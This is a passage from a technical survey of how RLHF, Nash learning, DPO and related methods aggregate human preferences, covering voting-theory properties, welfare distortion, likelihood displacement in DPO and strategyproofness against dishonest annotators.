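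The seventeen ballots contain such a cycle. A beats B by 5 votes, B beats C by 7 and C beats A by 1. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 7/13 (54 per cent), B 1/13 (8 per cent) and C 5/13 (38 per cent).

The same ballots show why Nash learning isn't monotonic. If the two annotators who rank B,A,C switch to A,B,C, A's margin over B grows from 5 to 9 and no other margin changes. C's probability rises to 9/17 and A's falls to 7/17, or 41 per cent. A becomes less likely despite gaining support, because weakening B helps C, the only response that beats A. This result concerns the solution of the game and doesn't show whether each step of training moves a model towards a preferred response.

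In Nash learning, adding a clone of response B doesn't change the probabilities of the other responses. The clone has the same margins as B against each of them, so the two share the probability B had alone.

#### Population-proportional alignment

RLHF and Nash learning can both ignore a large minority of annotators. With two responses and no drift penalty, both methods always return the one that 50.1 per cent of annotators prefer. Kim and colleagues want each response to be returned with a probability of at least $\alpha w$, where $w$ is the share of annotators who rank it first and $\alpha$, which is at most 1, is the strength of the guarantee.

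Pairwise comparisons set an upper limit on each response's first-choice share, though they don't determine the share itself. Everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to each rival, so its first-choice share can't exceed its lowest head-to-head share. The simplest policy based on this chooses each response with probability proportional to its limit. In the 60/40 example the limits are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which equal the first-choice shares. On the seventeen ballots the policy gives A 42 per cent, B 32 per cent and C 26 per cent, while the true first-choice shares are 35, 35 and 29 per cent.

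Kim and colleagues prove that their method satisfies monotonicity and Pareto optimality, and that it limits how much probability a group can capture by misreporting. However, a Condorcet winner gets only part of the probability. An adjustable setting shifts the policy towards the Condorcet winner, but the policy picks that winner with certainty only in the limit. The simple version is also sensitive to clones. If we add to the 60/40 data a paraphrase of A that annotators like exactly as much as A, the two together get 71 per cent instead of 60.

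#### Clone-robust reweighting

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) keep the Bradley–Terry model but give less weight to responses that have many near-copies. They prove that this weighted fit is robust to near-copies, unlike the standard fit with a penalty on large rewards. In an experiment with neural networks, near-copies affected the standard fit much more than the weighted one.

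In the 60/40 example, adding three paraphrases of A that annotators like exactly as much as A reduces C's share of the responses from a third to a sixth. That is below the one-fifth threshold, so the standard fit now ranks A above B. Weighting each of the four versions of A by a quarter restores C's share to a third and returns B to the top. Linear rewards have the same weakness, since two features are enough to give three responses any rewards as long as the responses' feature vectors don't lie on a line.

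The example also shows the limits of the weighted fit, which makes B's lead stable even though A is the Condorcet winner. Its rewards still follow average win rates, now weighted. So when every response can take any reward, the fit satisfies Pareto optimality and monotonicity, as Borda does, but like Borda it can go against majority preferences.

### How much welfare a method can lose

Whether a method satisfies a property does not determine how well it serves people on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) directly measures how much average utility a method loses. Distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half of the average utility that was possible.

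They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that an annotator prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa(u(x)-u(y))\big)$. A higher $\kappa$ means more decisive annotators. The key quantity is

$$D(\kappa)=\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}.$$

If each annotator makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below $D$ when there are many options. With more comparisons per annotator, the same limit applies to any rule that gives little probability to an option that loses to every other, which includes Borda and maximal lotteries. Nash learning achieves exactly $D$. Without a drift penalty, RLHF's distortion is always greater than $D$ and at most $D^2$:

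| $\kappa$ | Nash learning (the best possible) | RLHF at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

As $\kappa$ grows, RLHF's worst case approaches at least $\kappa$, about twice that of Nash learning. More decisive annotators make the worst case worse because their answers carry less information about how strongly they feel. At $\kappa=10$, an annotator picks the better response more than 99 per cent of the time whether the utility gap is 0.5 or 1.

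Gölz and colleagues prove the lower limit with a population whose comparisons carry no information. In an example with $\kappa=5$, 4.8 per cent of annotators value one response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values that response at 0 and all the others at 0.02. Every response therefore wins 50 per cent of its comparisons with any other, so the special response can't be identified from the comparisons, even though its average utility is 0.048 and every other response's is 0.019.

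The gap between the methods becomes far wider when the trained model has to stay close to the starting model, because RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with $\kappa$. Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve a response $c$ that the starting model almost never writes. Most annotators get a little value from $a$ and none from $b$, but a tiny minority loves $b$. The minority's votes can make $b$ beat $c$ slightly more often than $a$ does, so the fitted reward is higher for $b$ than for $a$. Training can't move the model far towards $c$, so it moves the model towards $b$ instead, even though $a$ is better. Nash learning keeps its limit of $D$ because it only has to do well against policies that are equally close to the starting model.

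This example needs comparison data that differ greatly from what the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether RLHF does so badly when the comparisons come from the starting model itself. They show that RLHF's distortion has no limit if the two responses in a pair are not chosen independently. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes between chatbots and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

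### When disagreement is only noise

These criticisms are much weaker if annotators want the same thing and only sometimes misjudge it. Siththaranjan and colleagues formalise this case by assuming that each person's utility for a response is its average utility plus independent random noise, with the same distribution for every response. Under a mild condition on the shape of that distribution, the fitted rewards rank the responses by average utility. Majority preferences then follow the same order, so Borda, leximax Copeland and Nash learning all favour the same response.

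The condition implies that if a majority prefers A to B, A should beat any third response at least as clearly as B does, which a developer can check. The 60/40 example fails this check because A beats C by only 60 to 40 while B beats C unanimously, so noise of this kind can't explain those preferences.

It also fails when some responses are more divisive than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off students who would rather not read about grants for low-income families. The comparisons favour skipping that information, even though doing so helps the majority slightly and hurts the minority badly.

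To detect such cases, they trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The response itself could explain 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

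This conflict affected safety on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 3.7 per cent for a model trained only on harmlessness. Judging each response by the low end of its predicted range cut the figure for the combined data to 13.4 per cent in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. The experiment shows that treating all disagreement as noise can be unsafe. It doesn't show how far annotators with the same instructions differ in their values, because the disagreement here came from two sets of instructions.

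Xiao and colleagues (2025) offer a defence of RLHF that doesn't depend on noise. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), they show that RLHF satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency if a single evaluator labels each comparison. The Borda equivalence suggests why. With one label for every pair, a response's Borda total is the number of responses it beats, so a response that beats all the others must have the highest total. If the labels form a ranking, the totals give the same ranking.

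On this reading, the majorities are counted from the recorded labels and may not match the population's. If a different random annotator labels each pair in the 60/40 example, A beats both rivals in only 36 per cent of datasets, B beats both in 40 per cent, and the remaining 24 per cent contain a cycle. The argument also requires a label for every pair, but a developer who keeps sampling new responses will leave most pairs unlabelled. The reward model then has to infer the missing labels from features, which brings back the failures of linear rewards.

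### The methods compared

In the table, "majority" means pairwise majority consistency for methods that return a ranking and Condorcet consistency for those that return probabilities. "Proved" and "refuted" also cover results shown by the short arguments above. "Unknown" means that none of the works discussed here settles the question. The distortion column assumes no drift penalty.

| Method | Pareto optimality | Majority | Monotonicity | Clones | Distortion |
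|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, any rewards possible | Proved | Refuted | Proved | Refuted | Above $D$, at most $D^2$ |
| Bradley–Terry, linear rewards | Refuted | Refuted | Unknown | Refuted | Unknown |
| Bradley–Terry, linear rewards, evenly spread data | Proved | Refuted | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality | Proved | Proved | Proved for the top response | Refuted | Unknown |
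| Nash learning | Proved | Proved | Refuted | Proved for exact copies | $D$, the best possible |
| Population-proportional alignment | Proved | Refuted | Proved | Refuted for the simple version | Unknown |
| Clone-robust reweighting, any rewards possible | Proved | Refuted | Proved | Proved | Unknown |

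## Whether training on a preference moves the model towards it

When developers train a model on "$y$ is better than $z$", they want it to write $y$ more often. Direct preference optimization, a widely used way of training on comparisons, can instead make the model less likely to write $y$ than it was before. A voting rule can be monotonic (more support never hurts an option) even if a network trained on the same votes isn't, so developers have to check the network separately.

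### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, retrace the derivation. In standard RLHF, the ideal trained model $\pi$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

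$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Here $\beta$ is the weight of the drift penalty, so it is the reciprocal of the $\beta$ in earlier sections. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

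$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(z\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x)}\right).$$

This loss depends only on how much $y$ has gained on $z$. Suppose a user asks whether to mix bleach with ammonia, and an annotator prefers "No" to "Never". With invented probabilities and $\beta=1$, training could end in either of these ways:

| | Before training | Intended result | Equally good for the loss |
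|---|---|---|---|
| No | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Never | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Yes | 10% | 10% | 55% |
| Ratio of No to Never | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

In the last column, the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one has grown, but both have lost probability and the dangerous answer is now the most likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for when preferred responses become less likely. It is benign if the probability goes to responses that are just as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

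Training on a preference can greatly lower the log-probability of the preferred responses. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, on 100 preference pairs. The preferred responses' log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3. The rejected responses' log-probability fell much further, from −258.9 to −436.9, so the gap between the two grew from 11.7 to 128.6.

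### Versions of monotonicity for trained models

Whether DPO counts as monotonic depends on what we measure. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, distinguish several versions of the property. A response's score $s_y$ can be its reward or its logit, the number that a model converts into a probability. After training on "$y$ is better than $z$", the versions require the following:

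| Version | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Pairwise | $y$'s lead over $z$ in score doesn't shrink |
| Individual score | $y$'s score doesn't fall and $z$'s doesn't rise |
| Individual probability | $y$'s probability doesn't fall and $z$'s doesn't rise |
| Fully pairwise | $y$'s lead over every other response doesn't shrink |

A response's score can rise while its probability falls, because the probability also depends on its competitors. If $y$'s logit rises by 0.1 and everything else's rises by 1, $y$ becomes less likely. Fully pairwise monotonicity rules this out for $y$, since

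$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{w\neq y}e^{-(s_y-s_w)}}$$

can only grow when $y$ gains on every rival.

Each version can be local, covering only the addition of one comparison with a very small weight, or global, covering any number of added comparisons. It can also apply to either the minimum of the loss or a single gradient step. The first compares models fully trained with and without the new data, while the second concerns one small update to the parameters, based on some of the data. A model could pass one test and fail another, so a claim that a method is monotonic means little unless we know which version it refers to.

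### Why the gap moves in the right direction

Bareilles and colleagues prove local pairwise monotonicity for a broad family of methods. Each method chooses parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\text{Loss}(\theta\mid D)=R(\theta)+\sum_{(x,y,z,c)\in D}\ell\big(s_y(\theta)-s_z(\theta),\,c\big),$$

where $D$ is the dataset, $c$ records which response won and possibly by how much, and $R$ is an optional penalty on the parameters. DPO and standard reward-model training both have this form.

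The theorem assumes that the scores and the loss are smooth, and that the loss for the strongest possible verdict in favour of $y$ always falls as $y$'s lead over $z$ grows. Training must have reached a point $\theta^*$ where the gradient is zero and the loss curves upwards in every direction. It must also be possible to change $y$'s lead by changing the parameters. Under these assumptions, adding the comparison with a small enough weight $\varepsilon$ increases $y$'s lead.

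To see why, let $g$ be the direction in parameter space that widens the gap fastest. Before the addition, the existing data and the penalty balance exactly, so nothing pushes the parameters away from $\theta^*$. The new comparison adds a push of size $\varepsilon\alpha$ along $g$, where $\alpha>0$ is the rate at which its loss falls as the gap widens. The parameters move until the old data push back equally hard. How far they move in each direction depends on the curvature there, which the matrix $H$ of second derivatives describes. To first order, the parameters move by $\varepsilon\alpha H^{-1}g$ and the gap changes by

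$$\varepsilon\alpha\,g^{\top}H^{-1}g.$$

The old data can turn the movement away from $g$, but always by less than a right angle, because $H$ is positive definite (which is what curving upwards in every direction means). So part of the movement still widens the gap, and the expression is positive.

This result doesn't cover either response's own probability. It also doesn't apply to some methods that look similar to DPO. Identity preference optimization (IPO), for example, uses the loss $(1-s)^2$, where $s$ is $y$'s lead. If the lead is already 3, another vote for $y$ pulls it back towards 1.

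Requiring a minimum is also restrictive. If a model can satisfy every comparison in its training data, widening all the gaps always lowers the DPO loss, so no minimum exists. Sasaki and Sato analyse this case in a linear approximation of DPO, where training settles on a direction but never reaches an end point. Bareilles and colleagues show that a single, small enough gradient step on one comparison widens its gap even if no minimum exists.

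Global pairwise monotonicity has been proved for models whose scores are linear in their parameters, given a convex loss and a suitable penalty. Under those conditions, adding comparisons that favour one option over another never lowers its score relative to the other, however many are added. Language models aren't linear in their parameters, so a large batch of such comparisons could still narrow a score gap that a very small addition would widen.

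### How the preferred response can lose probability

Training a linear model on a preference can still lower the preferred response's score. In *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) describe each response by two features. $a$ is at (1, 0), $b$ at (2, 0) and $c$ at (0, 1), and a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose both weights start at zero, so each response has probability 1/3, and an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$.

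Since $b$ has more of the first feature, training lowers that feature's weight. If the weight falls to −1, the scores become −1 for $a$, −2 for $b$ and 0 for $c$, which give probabilities of 24, 9 and 67 per cent. The preferred response, $a$, has become more likely relative to the rejected response, $b$, but it is less likely than before and now less likely than $c$, which was not in any comparison. Bradley–Terry training with linear rewards is therefore not monotonic, which the previous section's comparison of methods had left open.

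Bareilles and colleagues give the general condition for one small gradient step. The preferred response's score rises if

$$\|\nabla s_y\|^2>\nabla s_y\cdot\nabla s_z,$$

where $\nabla s_y$ is the direction in parameter space that raises $y$'s score fastest. The left side measures how much the step raises $y$ directly, and the right side how much pushing $z$ down also lowers $y$. In the example these are 1 and 2, so $a$'s score falls.

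Razin and colleagues found a similar expression for language models. Their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score replaces the gradients with the model's internal vectors for the two responses, summed over the words. It subtracts the squared length of $y$'s vector from the overlap between the two vectors, so a higher score predicts a larger fall in $y$'s probability. In tests on subsets of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, ranking the subsets by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the severity of the fall. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the severity.

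A response can also lose probability because the model already favours it more strongly than the annotators do. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises a response's probability when its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance implied by the model. If the model implies that a response wins 90 per cent of its comparisons but annotators choose it in only 70 per cent, training lowers its probability even though it usually wins. This is a reasonable correction, unlike the accidental fall in the probability of $a$ described above.

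### Experiments with language models

Bareilles and colleagues trained six Llama models with DPO on UltraFeedback. The models had 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters, and each size came in a base version and an instruct version already trained to follow instructions. The researchers compared the scores of the chosen and rejected responses before and after each gradient step. If individual scores were monotonic, the chosen responses' scores would never fall and the rejected responses' scores would never rise, but both sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The base models seemed to behave better than the instruct models, but the researchers call this difference far from robust.

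The experiment shows that failures occur in ordinary training, but without a reported violation rate, we can't tell how common they are. It covers one family of fairly small models and one dataset. It tracks single steps, whereas the main theorem concerns the minimum of the loss, so it neither supports nor contradicts the theorem.

Razin and colleagues removed most complications by training each model on a single prompt with one-word answers. As OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", its probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", its probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

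They then tried to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two replies to every request, and they labelled refusals as better than compliance in the training data. For more than 70 per cent of the requests both replies were refusals, so a separate reward model ranked them. After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain these falls, because the data rewarded only refusals.

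### Models that guarantee monotonicity

Generalized Bradley–Terry models avoid the problem when every option has its own independent score. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) define them in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*. An annotator reports a number $r$, which is positive if $a$ is better than $b$ and larger if the difference is clearer. The probability of each report is proportional to

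$$f(r)\,e^{r(\theta_a-\theta_b)},$$

where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the scores and $f$, the root law, is the distribution of reports when two options are equally good. If $f$ allows only −1 and 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, apart from the scale of the scores.

With a penalty on large scores, the loss has exactly one minimum, and improving an option's results never lowers its score. Bareilles and colleagues strengthen this to global, fully pairwise monotonicity, so if the scores determine the probabilities, the option's probability can't fall either. However, an option that nobody has compared always scores zero. That is acceptable for scoring a fixed list of videos, as the recommendation platform Tournesol does with these models, but not for a language model that keeps writing new responses.

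Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues propose a model that can also score options that have not been compared. It computes each score as a weighted sum of the option's features (its embedding) and can bring the scores of similar options closer together. They prove that the guarantee still holds, meaning an option's score never falls when its comparison results improve, provided the features form what they call a diffusion embedding.

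An embedding is a diffusion embedding if, for every $\lambda>0$, the inverse of $G+\lambda I$ has no positive entries off the diagonal and each of its rows has a positive sum. Here $G$ is the table of overlaps between all the options' features. In the researchers' heat analogy, a comparison pumps heat from $b$ to $a$, and some of it spreads to similar options. The condition ensures that pumping heat towards $a$ never makes $a$ colder.

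The options $a$ at (1, 0) and $b$ at (2, 0) fail the test. The inverse is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda^2+5\lambda}\begin{pmatrix}4+\lambda&-2\\-2&1+\lambda\end{pmatrix},$$

and its second row has a negative sum whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. Categories always pass. For example, a video's score can be its channel's score plus an adjustment of its own, so one comparison also informs the scores of other videos on the same channel.

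The researchers also checked random embeddings against a broader condition that still guarantees monotonicity. Few embeddings satisfied it when options greatly outnumbered features, although giving each option its own adjustment helped. A language model has thousands of internal features but far more possible responses, so there is little reason to expect its embedding to satisfy the condition. The accuracy tests were also small, using synthetic comparisons and only 20 or 25 options. The result therefore proves that a model can generalise and remain monotonic, but it does not provide a ready replacement for DPO.

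### Attempts to fix DPO

The simplest fix is to change the data. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of refusal pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. In most of the discarded pairs, the two responses were too alike, such as two refusals. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred response also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. But filtering throws away nearly all the comparisons, and keeping more than 15 per cent of them brought the problem back.

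Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, instead look for a safer way to use pairs of similar responses. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each one makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into one update. The search therefore tests each change for the individual-probability version of monotonicity, although the combined update can still violate it on a particular pair. Their measurements on individual pairs are consistent with less displacement.

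Pipano and colleagues trace part of the problem to the drift penalty. DPO's loss is the same whether the penalty covers every possible response or only the responses in the dataset. If the penalty covers only the dataset, and some unseen response has at least as high a reward, the best policy gives every response in the dataset at most $1/e$, or about 37 per cent, of its starting probability. Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses a penalty that is smallest when a probability stays where it started.

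They tested both methods by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries with the original model's:

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Of the preferred responses that lost probability in DPO's first pass, 99.63 per cent kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with only 4.21 per cent under SquaredPO. SquaredPO still lowered the probability of preferred responses, but by less than DPO did. Its penalty satisfies a condition that the researchers prove is necessary, but not sufficient, for preventing displacement. SquaredPO also barely improved on the original model, so its main benefit here may be avoiding damage.

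*ACPO* (2026) reports displacement in models that process images as well as text, and reduces it by putting most of the training pressure on the rejected response. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that preferred responses also lose probability on held-out test data.

### Which version a safety evaluation should test

Pairwise monotonicity is the easiest version to satisfy and the least informative for safety. In the bleach example, the model passes that test even though "Yes" becomes its most likely answer. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that the loss controls the margin between two responses but not which responses gain the lost probability. A developer who reports only a growing margin, or the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, could miss a collapse in refusals.

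A safety evaluation should measure the total probability of a safe answer rather than the probability of one exact wording. If 20 percentage points of probability move from "No" to "No, never do that", the model is no less safe, even though the preferred wording has become less likely. A tester can estimate the total by sampling replies and counting the refusals.

To find out whether extra comparisons help, the tester can train one copy of the model with them and one without, then measure how often each copy refuses unsafe prompts that neither trained on. This tests the finished model and a realistic amount of data, which the local theorem doesn't cover. The tester should also report the share of prompts on which refusals became less common, since a few dangerous reversals may not show up in an average. With 100 replies per prompt, a refusal rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about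 5 percentage points, so the tester needs more samples before counting a small fall on a single prompt as a violation.

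## Feedback from people who gain by misreporting

Even honest comparisons can push a model the wrong way, and some annotators have reasons to be dishonest. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites studies in which many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, lied on screening questions to get better-paid work. Annotators who care how the finished model behaves have another reason to misreport, and how much they can gain depends on how the developer combines the reports.

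### Averages and medians

On a single scale, exaggeration can move the mean but not the median. Suppose five annotators want 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 sentences of safety advice in a certain kind of reply. The mean and the median are both 5. If the last annotator reports 29 instead of 9, the mean rises to 9, which is what that annotator wanted, but the median stays at 5.

The median becomes less attractive when annotators care about several features at once. Suppose three annotators' ideal amounts of humour, detail and warmth are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). The usual extension, the coordinatewise median, takes the median of each feature separately. Two of the three annotators want none of any given feature, so the result is (0,0,0), which is a distance of 1 from each ideal. The mean, (1/3,1/3,1/3), is 0.82 from each ideal, so all three would prefer it.

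The coordinatewise median went wrong here because it fell outside the region between the reports. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) points out that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the reports, always stays inside that region. In the example, it equals the mean. But it protects less well against misreporting than the coordinatewise median does.

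The coordinatewise median is strategyproof against individuals but not against groups. If the first two annotators both report (½,½,0), that becomes the result, which is 0.71 from each of their ideals instead of 1. It is 1.22 from the third annotator's ideal.

No other rule of this kind has a better worst case. Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, considers rules that don't use chance and annotators who like results less the further they are from their ideal. For three or more annotators and any number of features, Jia proves that the coordinatewise median has the best worst-case ratio of total distance to the smallest possible total, among strategyproof rules that treat annotators alike. That ratio never exceeds

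$$\sqrt{6\sqrt{3}-8}\approx 1.55.$$

In the example it is 1.22. Treating annotators unequally can help in small groups. With four annotators and at least three features, counting one annotator's report twice lowers the worst-case ratio from at least 1.49 to 1.41, but this advantage disappears as the group grows.

### What one dishonest annotator can do

Annotators in RLHF label comparisons rather than reporting an ideal point, and the developer infers what they value from the labels. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models this with $k$ annotators, each of whom values a response by a weighted sum of known features. An honest annotator labels according to their true weights, and a strategic one labels as if they had different weights. The aim is to maximise average utility.

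They first show that existing methods give annotators a reason to lie. For example, two annotators might have weights (1,0) and (0,1), with a response $a$ that has features (½,½) and a response $b$ that has features (¾,0). The total utility is 1 for $a$ and ¾ for $b$, so a method that maximises the total picks $a$. If the first annotator labels as if their weights were (1,−1), the apparent total becomes ½ for $a$ and ¾ for $b$. The method then picks $b$, and the first annotator's true utility rises from ½ to ¾. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the utility of the worst-off annotator.

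Lying can harm everyone else far more than it benefits the liar. In a simplified version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, the features are accuracy, praise for a certain company, and formality. Ten annotators give accuracy a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh gives praise a weight of 1. Each ignores the other features.

| | Accuracy | Praise | Formality | True total utility | Total after the lie |
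|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response $a$ | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Response $b$ | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

The eleventh annotator pretends to care only about formality, with a weight of 1. This makes $b$ win, which loses 99 per cent of the available utility and gains the annotator 0.01.

The liar's labels can be plausible. Under the Bradley–Terry model, more consistent choices indicate a stronger preference. If two responses differ by 1 on a single feature, each honest annotator picks the more accurate one 52 per cent of the time, while the liar picks the more formal one 73 per cent of the time. The method therefore treats the liar's preference as stronger. Because nobody actually cares about formality, the honest labels don't offset the lie.

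### The cost of complete strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a strategyproof method, which removes every incentive to lie, can be just as bad. In the worst case, any such method with $k$ annotators achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, or 1 per cent with 100 annotators.

The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem. There is one prompt, each candidate becomes a response, and each response has its own feature, so annotators can value the responses in any order. An annotator's first choice is worth 1 to them, their second choice is worth almost 1, and the rest are worth almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule must either be a dictatorship or allow at most two of the responses to ever win.

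Suppose the rule is a dictatorship, and everyone except the dictator ranks the dictator's favourite response last. Choosing that response gives a total utility of about 1. Choosing the dictator's second choice would give almost $k$ if it is everyone else's first choice. A rule that can only ever choose between two responses does no better, since both may be worth almost nothing to everyone.

The published proof doesn't establish the bound for every randomised method. It assumes that a strategyproof randomised rule must mix dictatorships with rules that choose between two fixed options. Gibbard's theorem also allows other rules that depend on one person's ballot, such as drawing an annotator at random and tossing a coin between their top two responses. The proof uses a profile in which everyone has a different favourite and the same second choice. There, the coin toss picks the shared second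 choice half the time and achieves about half the best welfare, well above $1/k$. This rule does badly if the shared choice is moved down to third place and its value is raised to almost 1, so the bound may still be provable with a harder profile.

### The pessimistic median

To do better than $1/k$, a developer has to rule out some of the cases the proof relies on. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the features can vary independently. For example, if a model can make replies longer or shorter and more or less formal, it must be able to combine any length with any level of formality. The average feature values the model can achieve then fill a hyperrectangle, a box in as many dimensions as there are features. In the election above, choosing one response excludes all the others, so the achievable values don't form a box.

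Suppose first that the developer knows each annotator's reported weights exactly. The method takes the coordinatewise median of the weights and trains the model to maximise the resulting reward. Since the features are independent, the best model pushes each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. Only the sign of the median matters, so the annotators are in effect holding a separate majority vote on each feature.

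An annotator who wants more of a feature can't gain by misreporting. If the median is positive, the feature is at its maximum. If the median is negative, more than half of the reported weights are negative, so reporting a larger positive weight doesn't change the median. The same argument applies to every feature separately, so the method is strategyproof.

A small example shows why the features have to be independent. Suppose the model can choose only between the earlier responses, $a$ at (½,½) and $b$ at (¾,0), and three annotators have weights (1, 0.4), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.9). The median is (0.7, 0.4), which scores $a$ at 0.55 and $b$ at 0.525, so $a$ wins. The first annotator values $b$ at 0.75 and $a$ at 0.70. By reporting a weight of 0 for the second feature, they lower its median to 0.2 and $a$'s score to 0.45, so $b$ wins. They value the second feature, but with only these two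 responses available, getting more of it means giving up some of the first.

In practice the developer has to estimate the weights from labels. The full method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has five steps:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry reward to each annotator's comparisons.
2. Draw a confidence region around each annotator's fitted weights. The region is narrow for features that the comparisons test well and wide for the others.
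3. Pick one set of weights from each region and take the coordinatewise median. Collect the medians from every possible combination of picks.
4. Score each candidate policy by its reward under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Return the policy with the highest score.

The fourth step, the pessimistic one, stops the method from choosing a policy that looks good only because the annotators' comparisons provide little information about it.

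Estimation also makes the method only approximately strategyproof. If an annotator mildly favours a feature, their confidence region may include negative weights, and the pessimistic score may then count them as opposed. Exaggerating moves the region away from zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, annotator $i$ gains no more from misreporting than

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

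where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per annotator and $C$ is a constant. The factor $\kappa_i$ is large if the annotator's comparisons say little about some policy that the model could adopt. It has to cover every policy because a lie could lead to any of them. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

If everyone is honest, the average utility falls short of the best possible by at most

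$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+C\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy, for the annotator whose data cover it worst. The same bound holds if each annotator uses any strategy that is at least as good as every alternative, whatever the others do. Such a strategy may exaggerate a weight but never reverses its sign, and this exaggeration doesn't make the result worse.

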